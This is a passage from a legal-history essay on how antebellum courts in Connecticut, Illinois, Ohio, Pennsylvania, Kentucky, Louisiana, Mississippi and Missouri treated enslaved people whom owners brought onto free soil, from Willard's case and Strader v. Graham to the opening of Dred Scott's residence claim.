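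Williams also argued, without relying on the word "left", that Bulloch could have no greater rights than a citizen of Connecticut, because his lawyers had conceded that comity gave him nothing. Citizens could not hold people born in the state after 1 March 1784 beyond a fixed age, at first 25 and later 21, and Jackson was now about 24. Bissell objected that the act did not cover her because she had been born in Georgia. Williams's argument would also seem to free a traveller's adult servant on the day she arrived, a result he did not want.

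### Passage and farm work in Illinois

Sarah Liles of Louisiana was travelling home from Kentucky through Illinois with a girl named Julia, whom she held as a slave. (This was not the Julia who had sued McKinney in Missouri.) Julia escaped, and Julius Willard hid her. A grand jury in Morgan County indicted him in March 1843 under a state law against harboring a slave who owed service to anyone in Illinois or elsewhere. Willard admitted the facts and disputed only the law, and the trial judge, Samuel Lockwood, fined him $20. If entering Illinois had freed Julia, there was no slave to harbor and Willard had committed no offence.

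In *Julius A. Willard v. The People of the State of Illinois* (1843), Justice Scates, writing for the Illinois Supreme Court, upheld the fine. The U.S. Supreme Court had ruled the year before that only Congress could legislate on the return of fugitives, but Scates treated the ban on harboring as a police measure to keep order along the borders with Kentucky and Missouri. He thought that the law of nations let citizens of one country pass peacefully through another for business or pleasure, and that fellow Americans should have at least the same right. The Illinois constitution did not let anyone "introduce" slavery into the state, but he thought a traveller passing through did not do so.

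Scates wrote that the case concerned Willard's guilt and did not decide whether Liles could have enforced her rights over Julia in Illinois. On that reasoning, Liles might have had no remedy against Julia herself, while anyone who sheltered Julia was committing a crime. Willard's lawyers had argued against this kind of arrangement, saying that a law punishing everyone who helped a class of people to stay free took away their freedom as surely as an open declaration would. They compared it to a law under which nobody could be punished for killing members of that class, a comparison Scates did not answer.

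Lockwood sat on the appeal from his own judgment and wrote a separate opinion, which Chief Justice Wilson joined. He accepted that Julia was not a fugitive under federal law, since her owner had brought her into the state, and that Illinois presumed everyone to be free. Only comity could make her an exception, and Lockwood thought it did, largely because the direct land route from Kentucky to Missouri crossed Illinois. Settlers had taken slaves along it for more than thirty years without objection, and the traffic had benefited the state. He reasoned that if passage freed people, everyone brought to Missouri as a slave by that route was now unlawfully enslaved there. He also thought that refusing passage would embitter the neighbouring states and might endanger the Union.

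He added that a refusal would not help enslaved people, who would only have to walk further to get around Illinois. This argument is weak. An owner would make the detour because some of the people with him might leave on free soil, and those people would have been better off with that chance.

The argument from geography does not fit Liles's journey very well either. Nobody needed to cross Illinois to get from Kentucky to Louisiana, because the Ohio and Mississippi rivers ran most of the way. Morgan County is in west-central Illinois, far north of any direct route. In Missouri, McGirk had excused only delays caused by something like necessity, so he might have questioned why Liles was in Morgan County. But the indictment described her as merely passing through, and Willard had admitted it.

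In the same term, the court upheld a similar conviction in *Eells v. People*, which the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed in 1852, according to the Illinois Courts website.

Four years after Willard's case, Wilson helped to decide what counted as passage. Robert Matson of Kentucky owned a farm in Coles County, in eastern Illinois. Each spring he brought enslaved people to work it, and he sent them back after the harvest so that none of them would acquire a residence. But Jane Bryant and four of her children had stayed for about two years by 1847, when they took refuge with antislavery neighbours after a threat to send them south. Matson tried to recover them through the local courts. Abraham Lincoln, then a congressman-elect, was one of his lawyers.

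Lincoln's side conceded that the family would have become free if Matson had settled them in Illinois permanently, but argued that he had put them on the farm only temporarily. Wilson and Justice Treat, who heard the case together, ordered the family's release. They held that an owner who kept people at work on an Illinois farm for two years was not in transit, whatever he said about his plans. The Connecticut majority had taken a similar view in Bulloch's case. The decision is less clear about the workers Matson sent home each autumn, though they too had come to Illinois to work.

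### Boats and travellers in Ohio

Ohio faced two slave states, Kentucky and Virginia, across the Ohio River, and steamboats carrying enslaved people regularly tied up at Cincinnati. It was hard to say whether such a boat was legally in Ohio. Virginia had kept the river when it gave up its claim to the land north of it, and Kentucky, once part of Virginia, inherited the river up to the low-water mark on the north bank. On a strict view, a boat at the Cincinnati landing might be in Kentucky when the river was low and in Ohio when it was high.

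Kentucky's judges saw that using the low-water mark as the state's boundary could give odd results. In 1830 the Court of Appeals of Kentucky heard a dispute under a statute about carrying Black passengers out of the state by boat. One side argued that a man who came aboard from Indiana had boarded in Kentucky, since Kentucky extended to the Indiana shore. The court replied that the same literal reasoning could prove that a boat arriving at Cincinnati had not yet taken him out of Kentucky.

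In *State v. Hoppess* (1845), an enslaved man named Watson left a steamboat that had stopped at Cincinnati, and Hoppess, who had charge of him, caught him on shore. Hoppess could rely on the federal act of 1793 only if Watson had escaped into Ohio from another state. The boat's location therefore mattered, because if the boat was already in Ohio, Hoppess had brought Watson into the state.

Siebert's *The Underground Railroad from Slavery to Freedom* (1898) sets out the other arguments for Watson, which survive in a report by Salmon P. Chase, later chief justice of the United States. The arguments were that the Northwest Ordinance had freed every slave in the territory, that its clause on runaways covered only people held in the original states, and that the act of 1793 denied a jury trial. The Supreme Court of Ohio, sitting on circuit, rejected them and held that owners had the same right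 to recapture runaways in the new states as in the old.

Judge Nathaniel Read accepted that an owner who voluntarily brought a slave into Ohio lost his claim to him. But he treated the river as a highway open to people from both banks, and a stop at a landing as part of its ordinary use. He therefore held that Watson became a fugitive when he went ashore, and returned him to Hoppess. Read considered a boat tied to the Ohio bank to be outside Ohio for this purpose, more because of the right of navigation than because of the exact position of the boundary. Under this rule, an owner kept his claim if he spent the night aboard at the landing but lost it if he took his slave to a room ashore.

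On land Ohio made no such allowance. In 1855 a man acting for a Kentucky slaveholder named Dennison brought Rosetta Armstead into the state. A federal commissioner found that she was not a fugitive because she had not escaped, as Ohio History Connection's *The Fugitive Slave Case* recounts, and she went free. The Supreme Court of Ohio went further the next year in the case of Poindexter, a Kentucky man whose owner had several times sent him across the river on business. He had gone back each time. Later he agreed to buy his freedom for $400, and when the owner sued on the notes that secured the price, Judge Bowen, in *Anderson v. Poindexter* (1856), held for the majority that there had been nothing left to sell. Poindexter had become free when he entered Ohio with his owner's permission. (Bowen cited Jackson's case in support but got it wrong, saying that her owner had gone away and left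 her in Connecticut and that she had become free at once.)

In Lydia's case, Mills had distinguished an errand like Poindexter's from settlement and assumed that such an errand freed nobody. But in 1849 Chief Justice Marshall of the Kentucky Court of Appeals remarked that if Ohio's ban on slavery were the only law that applied, he could not see how to deny freedom to someone who had been in Ohio "but for an hour or a moment". He supposed this only for the sake of argument and did not decide the case on that basis.

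### Safe passage and slavery on free soil

Swan's concurrence in *Anderson v. Poindexter* contains the fullest argument against any exception for travellers. Swan reasoned that if the Ohio legislature let visiting owners keep some power over their slaves while travelling or on short visits, that would be slavery, though in a milder form than Kentucky's, and the state constitution prohibited slavery. Because the legislature could not pass such a law, he argued, the judges could not create the same rule out of courtesy to Kentucky. He thought that calling the slave property did not avoid the problem, because property in a person was only another name for the owner's power to use that person as he liked.

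Swan was right that a slaveholder who brought a slave through a free state was asking for more than passage. A Kentuckian could cross Ohio as freely as anyone else, but he also wanted to hold another person against her will on the way. To allow this, the state had to let him use force, use its own force for him, or at least punish people like Willard who interfered, and none of these was neutral, however short the visit.

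The case for safe passage was mainly practical. Settlers had relied on the road across Illinois for a generation, and suddenly refusing them passage could have led to retaliation or violence on the border. Lockwood's fears for the Union do not look foolish in hindsight. But he presented comity as a matter of judicial discretion, and Swan had a good answer to that where a constitution forbade slavery outright. Legislators are better placed than judges to weigh good relations against principle, and Connecticut's legislators had arguably done so in 1774. Illinois was a harder case because its constitution prohibited introducing slavery, which left more room for travellers, and its legislature had passed the law against harboring slaves from elsewhere.

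Swan's argument also leaves open whether the states had agreed to safe passage in the U.S. Constitution, as they had agreed to return fugitives. He insisted that the fugitive slave clause was the only provision on the subject, but a federal judge in Philadelphia had recently taken a different view.

### Jane Johnson on the Camden ferry

John Hill Wheeler of North Carolina, the U.S. minister to Nicaragua, passed through Philadelphia on 18 July 1855 on his way from Washington to New York. He was traveling with Jane Johnson and two of her sons, whom he held as slaves. They arrived by train and waited a few hours at a hotel near the Delaware River for the ferry to New Jersey. Johnson told Black workers at the hotel that she wanted to be free, and they got word to William Still, a Black abolitionist who helped people escaping from slavery. Still went to the ferry with Passmore Williamson, an officer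 of the Pennsylvania Abolition Society.

Williamson told Johnson that she was free under Pennsylvania law and could leave if she wished. She went ashore with her sons while several Black porters held Wheeler back, and Still took the family away in a carriage. Pennsylvania had repealed its grace period in 1847 without mentioning owners who were only passing through.

Wheeler asked John Kane, the federal district judge, for a writ of habeas corpus against Williamson. The writ was meant to release prisoners, but Wheeler used it to try to recover slaves, and Gordan calls the proceeding "perverse". Williamson answered that Johnson and her sons had never been in his custody. Kane thought the answer evasive and jailed him for contempt. Williamson stayed in prison for about three months.

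Kane wrote that he knew of no Pennsylvania statute that took away a North Carolinian's property because the owner had found it necessary or convenient to cross the state, and he doubted that a federal court could treat such a statute as valid. His first claim is hard to reconcile with the act of 1780, under which nobody could be a slave in Pennsylvania unless an exception applied. His doubt about validity went well beyond the Illinois decision, in which Lockwood had asked whether Illinois should choose to allow passage. Kane implied that Pennsylvania had no choice. He did not need to go so far, since he could punish an evasive answer whether or not Johnson was a slave.

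In August, when the state tried Still and the porters over the incident, Johnson came to court and testified that she had left Wheeler of her own free will, contradicting the claim that Williamson had abducted her. In September, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania refused to release Williamson because it would not review another court's finding of contempt. Justice Knox dissented, arguing that state law decided the status of anyone whom an owner voluntarily brought into the state and that Kane had no jurisdiction.

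Knox had the stronger argument on the constitutional text. The fugitive slave clause did not cover Johnson, because Wheeler had brought her to Philadelphia himself, and no other clause mentions a right to travel with slaves. An owner could try to derive one from the rights of citizens in other states, as Scates had suggested and McGirk had assumed in 1833. But neither judge explained why a citizen's right to travel should include holding someone else captive.

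### Whether geography explains the differences

| State | Bordering slave states | Owner passing through | Owner staying longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, 1836 | None | Undecided | No power to hold anyone |
| Connecticut, 1837 | None | Protected | Two years too long; shorter stays uncertain |
| Illinois, 1843–1847 | Kentucky, Missouri | Protected | Two years' farm work too long; shorter stays uncertain |
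| Ohio, 1845–1856 | Kentucky, Virginia | Protected on the river only | No power to hold anyone |
| Pennsylvania, 1847–1855 | Delaware, Maryland, Virginia | Disputed | No power to hold anyone |

Geography explains some of this. Lockwood relied on it openly, as Shaw had when he left the question of necessary passage undecided. Indiana also lay on the route west and seems to fit. The Illinois attorney general cited an Indiana judge who had upheld an owner's right to pass through on business or pleasure.

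Ohio does not fit this pattern. It had a longer border with slave states than Massachusetts or Connecticut did, and settlers crossed it on the way west, yet its judges made no allowance for slaveholders travelling by land. Its position may explain why they made an exception for boats, since closing the river's landings to slaveholders would have disrupted trade on both banks. Connecticut also fits poorly. It had no slave state next to it but still protected slaveholders passing through, because its judges were interpreting a law from a time when its neighbours had slaves.

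The wording of each state's law explains more of the differences between the states. Ohio's constitution banned slavery in the state, the Illinois constitution banned its introduction, and Connecticut's legislature had forbidden people to leave slaves there. The date probably mattered as well. New York and Pennsylvania ended their grace periods in the 1840s, and Ohio's court freed a man in 1856 because he had run a few errands there. By then, the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 had made many Northerners less willing to accommodate slaveholders. Five states are too few to separate the effects of wording and date confidently, particularly as Illinois gave its main ruling on passage more than ten years before Ohio.

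## Strader v. Graham and the effect of returning home, 1837 to 1851

Kentucky's judges settled in the 1840s that a short visit to a free state with the owner's permission gave an enslaved person no claim to freedom after returning. The leading case concerned three musicians, and in Strader v. Graham (1851) the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to that decision on the ground that only Kentucky law governed people who had come back to Kentucky. Ohio's judges held in 1856 that Poindexter had become free by running errands across the river, although he had gone home to Kentucky after each one. Kentucky's judges would have treated him as a slave.

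### Graham's musicians

Christopher Graham was a doctor who ran a guesthouse at Harrodsburg Springs, a Kentucky resort. He held three young men, Reuben, Henry and George, as slaves. They waited at table and, during the resort season, played music for his guests. On 30 August 1837 Graham signed a paper allowing Henry and Reuben, who were in their late teens, to live in Louisville and train under a bandleader named Williams, a free Black man. Williams could take them to Cincinnati, to New Albany in Indiana, or as far south as New Orleans if it suited his business. He was to board and clothe them but paid Graham nothing. Graham wrote that they were "slaves for life" and that he did not fear they would ever be untrue to their duty.

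In *Graham v. Strader & Gorman* (1844), the Court of Appeals of Kentucky recounted that they had played with Williams once in Cincinnati, once or twice in Madison, Indiana, and two or three times in New Albany. They performed at balls and similar events, then returned to Louisville. One witness said that George had joined them on a trip in May 1837, before Graham signed the paper, but another denied that Graham had ever placed George with Williams. For about two years before their escape, all three were based mainly in Lexington. They could play in nearby towns if they gave Graham their earnings above expenses.

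In late January 1841 the three men boarded the steamboat *Pike* at Louisville with instruments and music books worth about $250. The boat took them to Cincinnati, and from there they escaped to Canada. Graham spent between $700 and $1,000 trying to get them back.

He then sued the boat's owners, Jacob Strader and James Gorman. Under an 1824 Kentucky statute, a captain who took a slave out of the state without the owner's permission had to pay for the loss, and a court could have the boat sold to raise the money. An 1828 act made the boat's owners and several of its officers liable too. Strader and Gorman argued that Graham had given permission. They also argued that the men were already free when they boarded, so the *Pike* had not carried off any slaves.

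Reuben, Henry and George were not parties to the case. They were out of Graham's reach in Canada, and the people arguing for their freedom were two businessmen who wanted to avoid paying damages. (Willard had used the same kind of defence in Illinois when the state prosecuted him for hiding Julia.)

The Louisville Chancery Court judge first read the 1837 paper as permission for any steamboat to carry Henry and Reuben, and a jury gave Graham $1,000 for George alone. Both sides appealed. In 1844 Judge Marshall, writing for the Court of Appeals, held that the paper let Williams take the two men out of the state but did not let them travel by themselves. It had lapsed when they left his care, and nobody on the *Pike* had heard of it. He also rejected the argument that they were free. After a new hearing Graham won $3,000 for all three, and the Court of Appeals affirmed the award in 1847.

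### Whether the men had ever been free

Marshall started from the exception for travellers and sojourners that Mills had made in Lydia's case. Henry and Reuben had spent a few hours at a time in Ohio and Indiana, in the charge of Graham's agent, and had come back willingly. Marshall was willing to assume that an Ohio court could have protected them if they had asked. An owner who took a slave across the river therefore risked losing him. But Marshall saw no principle that would let a slave who had come home without claiming his freedom in an Ohio court claim it in Kentucky.

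The boat owners stressed that the two men had gone there to work for pay. In Missouri, two days' hired work in Illinois had been enough to free Julia, but Marshall thought the wages made no difference. He reasoned that an owner who could bring a slave into Ohio could also use the slave's services there, and that by charging other people for those services he was asserting his ownership, not giving it up.

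Marshall also objected on grounds of comity. He thought that if the free states would not respect a Kentuckian's property while he was visiting, Kentucky would be going much too far by taking it away after he had brought it home. Mills had reasoned the other way in 1820, when he warned that Indiana might retaliate if Kentucky ignored its law.

Marshall quoted Lord Stowell in support. Stowell had held in 1827 that Grace James was free while she lived in England but was a slave again once she returned to Antigua. According to the Law Gazette, the abolitionists had expected a better result because Stowell was known to oppose slavery.

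Stowell's theory is reattachment in the strict sense, in which a person is really free between two periods of slavery. Marshall did not adopt it. By the time the case came back to him, he had learned that his earlier opinion was being read as if he had, and he corrected this misreading in the Court of Appeals of Kentucky's second decision, *Strader v. Graham* (1847). He wrote that he had conceded nothing to suggest that the men "were ever free, or could properly have become so" on a temporary visit.

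Suppose Ann's Kentucky owner takes her to Ohio for two weeks and nobody goes to court there. The results under each doctrine are below, though some entries for a forced return are inferences from the judges' reasoning.

| Doctrine | Ann in Ohio | Back in Kentucky willingly | Back in Kentucky by force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once free, always free, as the boat owners argued it | Free | Free | Free |
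| Reattachment (Stowell, 1827) | Free | Slave | Probably a slave |
| Waiver (Shaw, 1836) | Nobody may hold her | Slave, in his tentative view | Undecided |
| Kentucky's rule for visits (Marshall, from 1844) | Could perhaps claim freedom there | Slave | Probably a slave |

Mills had found no law that could turn a free person into a slave at the Kentucky border, which is a problem for reattachment. Marshall's version avoids this problem because Kentucky needs no such law if it never recognized the freedom. But the theory depends on a fiction. In a later case, Marshall was inclined to treat owner and slave as if Kentucky law had governed them throughout their absence from the state.

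### Jones and Crittenden

Strader and Gorman took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court. Section 25 of the Judiciary Act of 1789 let that court review a state court's judgment only on certain federal grounds, such as the rejection of a defence based on the U.S. Constitution or an act of Congress. So the boat owners had to show that the Kentucky courts had disregarded a federal law, and they relied mainly on the Northwest Ordinance.

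Their lawyer, Jones, argued that Henry and Reuben became free the instant they touched the soil of Ohio or Indiana with Graham's consent, and that their freedom "could never afterwards be dissociated from them". Kentucky could punish people for carrying off slaves, he said, but it could not enslave someone whom the Ordinance had freed. He called it "a monstrosity in morals and in law" that a free man could turn himself back into a slave by going home, and asked what law could restore his former condition.

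Jones also used a written argument by another lawyer, Duncan, who reasoned that if an Ohio farmer could hire slaves from Kentucky for a day without freeing them, he could hire them for a year, and then for any number of years. The owner could always answer that he lived in a slave state and had never meant to change his slaves' permanent home. Williams, the Connecticut chief justice, had used much the same argument in Nancy Jackson's case.

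John Crittenden, then U.S. attorney general, replied for Graham that there had been "no residence at all". He understated the evidence by describing a visit to Madison for part of one night, when the men had made several trips. Congress had not passed the Ordinance, he said, "to catch up a wandering fiddler" who crossed the river to play at a ball. If Jones was right, Crittenden argued, the Ohio would be like the Styx, the river of the dead in Greek myth, which nobody could cross a second time. Ordinary dealings between neighbours on the two banks would end, and something like border warfare might replace them.

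Crittenden relied mainly on the men's voluntary return to Kentucky. The question before the Court was their status there after they returned, which he thought was a matter of local law for Kentucky's judges. He also argued that the boat owners could not raise the issue, because any right to freedom belonged personally to the men, who had never claimed it in court.

In support, he cited Shaw's opinion in Med's case as deciding that a person who goes home voluntarily is again a slave. This overstated the opinion, because Shaw had left the point open, as Marshall had correctly reported in 1844.

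Both lawyers' rules led to results that few judges of the time would have accepted. Under Jones's rule, a Kentuckian who sent an enslaved man across the river for an hour permanently lost ownership of him. Crittenden argued that only domicile mattered, which would have let a Kentucky owner hire out a gang of slaves in Ohio for ten years and still bring them home as slaves. Mills's distinction between settlers and visitors fell between the two rules, but it did not cover workers whose owner stayed at home.

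### What the Supreme Court decided

The U.S. Supreme Court announced its decision on 6 January 1851. Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote that every state had "an undoubted right to determine the status" of the people domiciled in it, except where the U.S. Constitution limited that right. He found nothing in the Constitution that controlled Kentucky's law on this subject. The men's condition after their return therefore "depended altogether upon the laws of that state". Kentucky's highest court had decided that they were still slaves under those laws, and its judgment was conclusive. The Supreme Court had no jurisdiction and dismissed the case, so Graham kept his $3,000.

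Taney wrote that Kentucky could determine for itself whether the men's work in another state "should or should not make them free on their return". He did not say whether they had been free in Cincinnati, whether Kentucky's judges had been right, or whether slavery reattaches when a freed person returns to a slave state. Slave states could still keep the rule "once free, always free", as Missouri did for another year.

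Writers on the case sometimes blur this. Keyser (2020), in *American Legal History to the 1860s*, connects *Strader* with proslavery lawyers' use of Stowell's judgment. Crittenden did cite that judgment, and Taney reached a compatible result, but Taney's opinion does not mention Stowell. Wiecek (1986), in *Strader v. Graham*, writes that Kentucky's judges held that slave status reattached, which is the reading Marshall took care to reject.

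Wiecek also sees a threat in Taney's exception for limits imposed by the Constitution, which he thinks hinted that the Constitution might override Northern abolition laws or laws on how long a visiting slave could stay. Taney may have had something like that in mind, but the exception is weak evidence of it. The fugitive slave clause already limited a free state's power over the status of people within it, so any careful statement of the rule needed an exception.

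The word "domiciled", which Wiecek's summary of the rule leaves out, is at least as important. Enslaved people normally could not choose a domicile, because the law assigned them their owner's. Taney's rule thus gave Kentucky power over Henry and Reuben because Graham lived there. It did not define Ohio's power over them while they were visiting, so it neither supported nor undermined decisions such as Shaw's.

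### Taney's remarks on the Northwest Ordinance

The boat owners' claim to be heard depended heavily on the Ordinance, so Taney had to address it. His first answer, which was enough to reject the argument, was that a law for governing a particular territory had no force outside it. Even if the Ordinance was still in force, it could no more decide a person's status in Kentucky than Ohio's laws could.

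He also declared that the Ordinance was not in force anywhere. The Court had already held that it ceased to apply in Louisiana when Louisiana became a state, and he saw no reason to treat Ohio differently. If it still bound some states, they would be inferior to the others, and the Court would constantly supervise their domestic laws. In his view, the Ordinance lost its own authority when the Constitution took effect. Its provisions continued in the territory only because Congress re-enacted them in August 1789, and they survived in the states later formed there only where state law preserved them.

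Two justices agreed that the case had to be dismissed but objected to these remarks. John McLean of Ohio reasoned that Ohio's constitution had replaced the Ordinance on slavery, because it contained its own ban and Congress had accepted that ban when it admitted the state. Any claim to freedom therefore had to arise under state law. He considered everything else Taney had said about the Ordinance "extra-judicial", meaning that it was not part of the decision.

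John Catron of Tennessee also thought that Ohio and Congress had replaced the Ordinance's article on slavery by agreement. The Ordinance allowed changes by common consent, and Ohio's constitution had kept the ban on slavery but left out the provision on runaways. Catron was worried about another article, which guaranteed free navigation of the waters leading into the Mississippi and the St. Lawrence, and of the portages between them. State courts in the region had treated that article as binding for thirty years. He did not want to cast doubt on it in a case about something else, particularly as state judges might ignore what the Court said.

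McLean's criticism seems right. The Court could have dismissed the case on Taney's first answer or on McLean's reasoning, without deciding whether any of the Ordinance was still in force. In 1851 Taney's remarks on the Ordinance made little practical difference to slavery in Ohio or Indiana, since both states' constitutions prohibited it. Wiecek suggests that the remarks raised a doubt about whether Congress could make a lasting ban on slavery a condition of admitting a new state. That doubt follows from Taney's point about equality between the states, and it helps to explain why McLean wanted the Court to leave the Ordinance's status undecided. Lawyers soon used the ruling on jurisdiction against Dred Scott.

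### Visits, court orders and six months in Pennsylvania

Kentucky's judges extended their rule in 1849, in a suit by a woman named America. She had helped bring up the infant daughter of her owner, Collins, after his wife died. The daughter later married and moved to Hillsborough, Ohio, and when she was ill in 1844, Collins sent America to look after her. America stayed about two weeks, came back, and soon made a second short visit. She sued in December 1846, and a jury found for her.

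In *Collins v. America*, Marshall set the verdict aside because the trial judge had in effect told the jury that any errand in Ohio would free America, the woman suing for her freedom. He held that the test was whether Collins had sent her there to live or only to visit. If Ohio was to be her home, she had become free on entering it, and returning voluntarily to Kentucky would not have changed that. If Collins had meant her to return in a few days or weeks, and she had done so, she was still a slave. The length of her stay mattered only as evidence of what Collins had intended.

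He was open about the interests of slaveholders, who lived along hundreds of miles of the Ohio River. Under the rule the jury had applied, an owner would lose a man by sending him across to put out a fire in a neighbour's house or to fetch a bucket of water. Almost anyone enslaved near the river could go free by proving a single trip.

Marshall also drew a comparison with Canada, which protected runaways as free people. Nobody supposed that a runaway who returned from Canada, or was brought back, was free in Kentucky. He inferred that being free under another country's law did not settle a person's status at home. The comparison is weak because a runaway left without the owner's consent, and consent was the main reason slave-state courts had given for freeing anyone.

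Maria's case, two years later, tested whether a court order would make a difference. In 1848 Rebecca Kirby of Kentucky took Maria on a pleasure trip to the East, stopping for three or four days in Washington County, Pennsylvania. A Black man named Brown obtained a writ of habeas corpus. The judge declared Maria a free woman who could go where she pleased, but she went back to Kentucky with Kirby and sued for her freedom in January 1850.

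The Court of Appeals of Kentucky, in *Maria v. Kirby* (1851), gave the order no effect. Marshall reasoned that the Pennsylvania judge had decided only that nobody could restrain Maria in Pennsylvania, and that Kentucky law still governed her status in Kentucky. He added that Maria had not asked for the writ and, according to the only witness, had told the judge that she would rather go home as Kirby's slave. He also reasoned that a ruling against her would not have been final, since she could have applied to one judge after another until she won. He did not mention the clause of the U.S. Constitution that requires each state to give "full faith and credit" to the judicial proceedings of the others.

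Maria, however, said that she had agreed to go back in return for certain promises, which Kirby then broke, according to the Digital Library on American Slavery's *Petition #20785001*, an abstract of her suit. She said she had made the agreement as a free woman and supposed that nobody could restrain her when she returned. Marshall treated her claim as resting only on the journey and the order, and his opinion does not discuss the promises. If she was telling the truth, she returned voluntarily but hardly chose to go back into slavery, and a court applying a rule based on voluntary return would need some way to distinguish the two.

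One kind of visit could still free a person permanently in Kentucky. In 1838 a Mrs. Trigg sent Clarissa, whom she held as a slave, to Philadelphia with a relative who needed treatment for her eyes. An acquaintance had warned Trigg that he thought Clarissa would become free if she stayed six months. Trigg expected the treatment to take a year but sent Clarissa anyway, trusting her to come back because her husband and children were in Kentucky and Trigg had promised to free her by will. Clarissa stayed more than six months, then went home, as both she and Trigg wished.

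In *Ferry v. Street* (1853), Judge Crenshaw of the Court of Appeals of Kentucky held that Clarissa was free. Pennsylvania limited how long visiting owners could keep slaves there, and Trigg had known about the limit and decided to take the risk. Clarissa therefore remained free after returning home, whether or not she had returned voluntarily. This would make little sense under Stowell's theory, which treated the return itself as decisive.

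Pennsylvania's repeal of the six-month limit in 1847 may have made it harder for enslaved visitors to prove their freedom after returning to Kentucky, even though it gave them more protection while they were in Pennsylvania. In Maria's case, Marshall said that Kentucky might respect a law with a fixed period, because a visiting slaveholder could learn of it and leave in time. He thought it unjust to enforce a law that freed a visitor's slave at once.

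Kentucky's retreat was therefore limited. Lydia would still have won in 1853, because her owner had settled in Indiana. But the judges had turned Mills's remarks about travellers into a rule that also covered enslaved people whose owners sent them across the river to work, and they now relied much more on Kentucky's own interests.

### Louisiana's act of 1846

Louisiana changed its rule by statute. In 1842 its legislature forbade owners to take slaves into free states. An act of 30 May 1846, quoted by the judges in *Eugenie v. Preval* (1847), went further. No slave could claim freedom "under the pretence" of having been in a country without slavery, or in a state where it was illegal, "with or without the consent" of the owner.

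The judges held that the act did not apply to claims that arose before it. But they also restated the older law more narrowly, saying that people had been freed by residence and domicile, not merely by being on free soil. That is hard to reconcile with the statement in *Marie Louise v. Marot* that one free moment in France was enough.

The act settled the matter for later journeys. In May 1847 a woman sailed from New Orleans to France with an enslaved servant, whom she sent home after three months there. The Supreme Court of Louisiana ruled in 1850 that the servant could not claim freedom, and it considered the owner's intentions immaterial. In *Henriette v. Heirs of Barnes* (1856), the act also defeated the claim of a woman whose owner had taken her to California, although the judges acknowledged that the claim would have been good under their earlier decisions.

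The court also began to doubt those decisions. *Liza v. Puissant* (1852) treats the principle that a person remained enslaved after a voluntary return as having "high authority", and cites Stowell, Shaw and *Strader*. *Strader* was not really authority for this, since Taney had left each state to choose its own rule.

The judges noted in *Barclay v. Sewell* (1857) that the act did not stop a Louisiana owner from expressly emancipating a slave in another state. It only prevented courts from inferring emancipation from a journey, the inference on which Martin had based Louisiana's old rule.

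### Mississippi and Edward Wells's daughter

Mississippi's highest court refused to recognize freedom even when an owner had deliberately granted it in a free state. Edward Wells of Madison County took his daughter, whom he held as a slave, to Ohio in 1846 and, by her account, freed her there. She later returned to Mississippi. He died in 1848, leaving her a watch, a bed and $3,000. In 1851 she moved to Cincinnati. She sued for the legacy as a resident of Ohio, and the executor replied that she was still a slave and could not inherit.

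She had reason to be confident, because as recently as 1858 the same court had held that an owner could take slaves to a free state and free them there if he did not intend to bring them back to live in Mississippi. It had also held that people freed this way could claim property left to them in Mississippi. The lower court decided in her favor.

Justice Harris reversed that decision in the Mississippi Supreme Court's *Mitchell v. Wells* (1859). He held that a person who had once been a slave in Mississippi could gain no rights there by being freed elsewhere. Mississippi could recognize any rights she had in Ohio only as a matter of comity, a favor that a state could withdraw at any time. He found a general policy against emancipation in the state's statutes, its history and even its climate and crops. In his view, Ohio had itself ended comity by making Black people citizens, and he asked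 whether Mississippi would also have to accept chimpanzees if Ohio made them citizens.

Harris could have decided the case on a narrower ground. Earlier decisions had refused to recognize trips to Ohio that owners made only to evade Mississippi's limits on emancipation, and the executor claimed that Wells had always meant to bring his daughter back. Harris instead chose a rule that would have defeated her claim even if she had never returned.

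Justice Handy dissented, arguing that the legislature set the state's policy and that judges could not enlarge it. The statutes restricted emancipation within Mississippi and emancipation by will, and barred freed people from moving into the state. None of them stopped a living owner from taking someone to Ohio and freeing her there. The strictest statute dated from 1857, and he did not think it could take away rights she already had. He also objected that the majority was overturning a settled line of decisions, including one only a year old.

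Handy had the better argument from Mississippi's own law. The majority's rule also went well beyond *Strader*. Taney had let Kentucky decide the status of people domiciled in Kentucky, but Wells's daughter was living in Ohio when she sued. Under Taney's rule, Ohio had at least as strong a claim to decide her status. Harris made her former domicile decisive for every right she might assert in Mississippi, however long she had lived elsewhere.

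In *Mathews v. Springer* (1871), the federal circuit court for the Southern District of Mississippi took a different view of the law as it had stood in 1858 and 1859. It held that people whose owner had taken them to Ohio to free them became free, and did not lose that freedom by coming back with him temporarily.

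## Dred Scott's claim from residence, 1846 to 1857

Dred Scott lived for about two years in Illinois and then at Fort Snelling, in territory that Congress had closed to slavery, before his owner brought him back to Missouri. Under the rules that Missouri's judges had followed since 1824, this residence made him free. The judges abandoned those rules in his case in 1852, and in 1857 the U.S. Supreme Court also held that he was still a slave. Scott's claim was an ordinary one from residence, and Justice Samuel Nelson rejected it without ruling on citizenship or slavery in the territories, the subjects for which the 1857 decision is famous.

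### Rock Island and Fort Snelling

Scott's owner, John Emerson, was an army surgeon. In 1854 the lawyers on both sides signed a short statement of where Emerson had taken Scott. Howard's *Report of the Decision of the Supreme Court of the United States* prints the statement in full. The Missouri State Archives' *Missouri's Dred Scott Case, 1846-1857* gives a more detailed account, which differs from the statement on several points.

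| Dred Scott's whereabouts | Agreed statement, 1854 | Missouri State Archives |
|---|---|---|
| Rock Island, Illinois | 1834 to April or May 1836 | December 1833 to May 1836 |
| Fort Snelling, now in Minnesota | 1836 to 1838 | May 1836 to April 1838, and again from October 1838 to May 1840 |
| Louisiana | Not mentioned | Spring and summer of 1838 |
| Final return to Missouri | 1838 | 1840 |

Some of the missing details would have helped Scott. In October 1837 Emerson left Fort Snelling for a posting in St. Louis that he had repeatedly requested. Scott and his wife, Harriet, stayed behind, and other people at the fort hired them until Emerson sent for them the next spring. Although the army had ordered Emerson to the fort, it had not required him to leave the Scotts there working for others.

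The journey to Louisiana was less helpful to the Scotts' claim. Emerson was by then stationed there, and they travelled to join him in a slave state at his request. A judge who believed that slavery reattached on a voluntary return could have held that they lost any freedom they had gained so far, although they then spent another year and a half at Fort Snelling. The federal judges had only the short statement and considered none of this.

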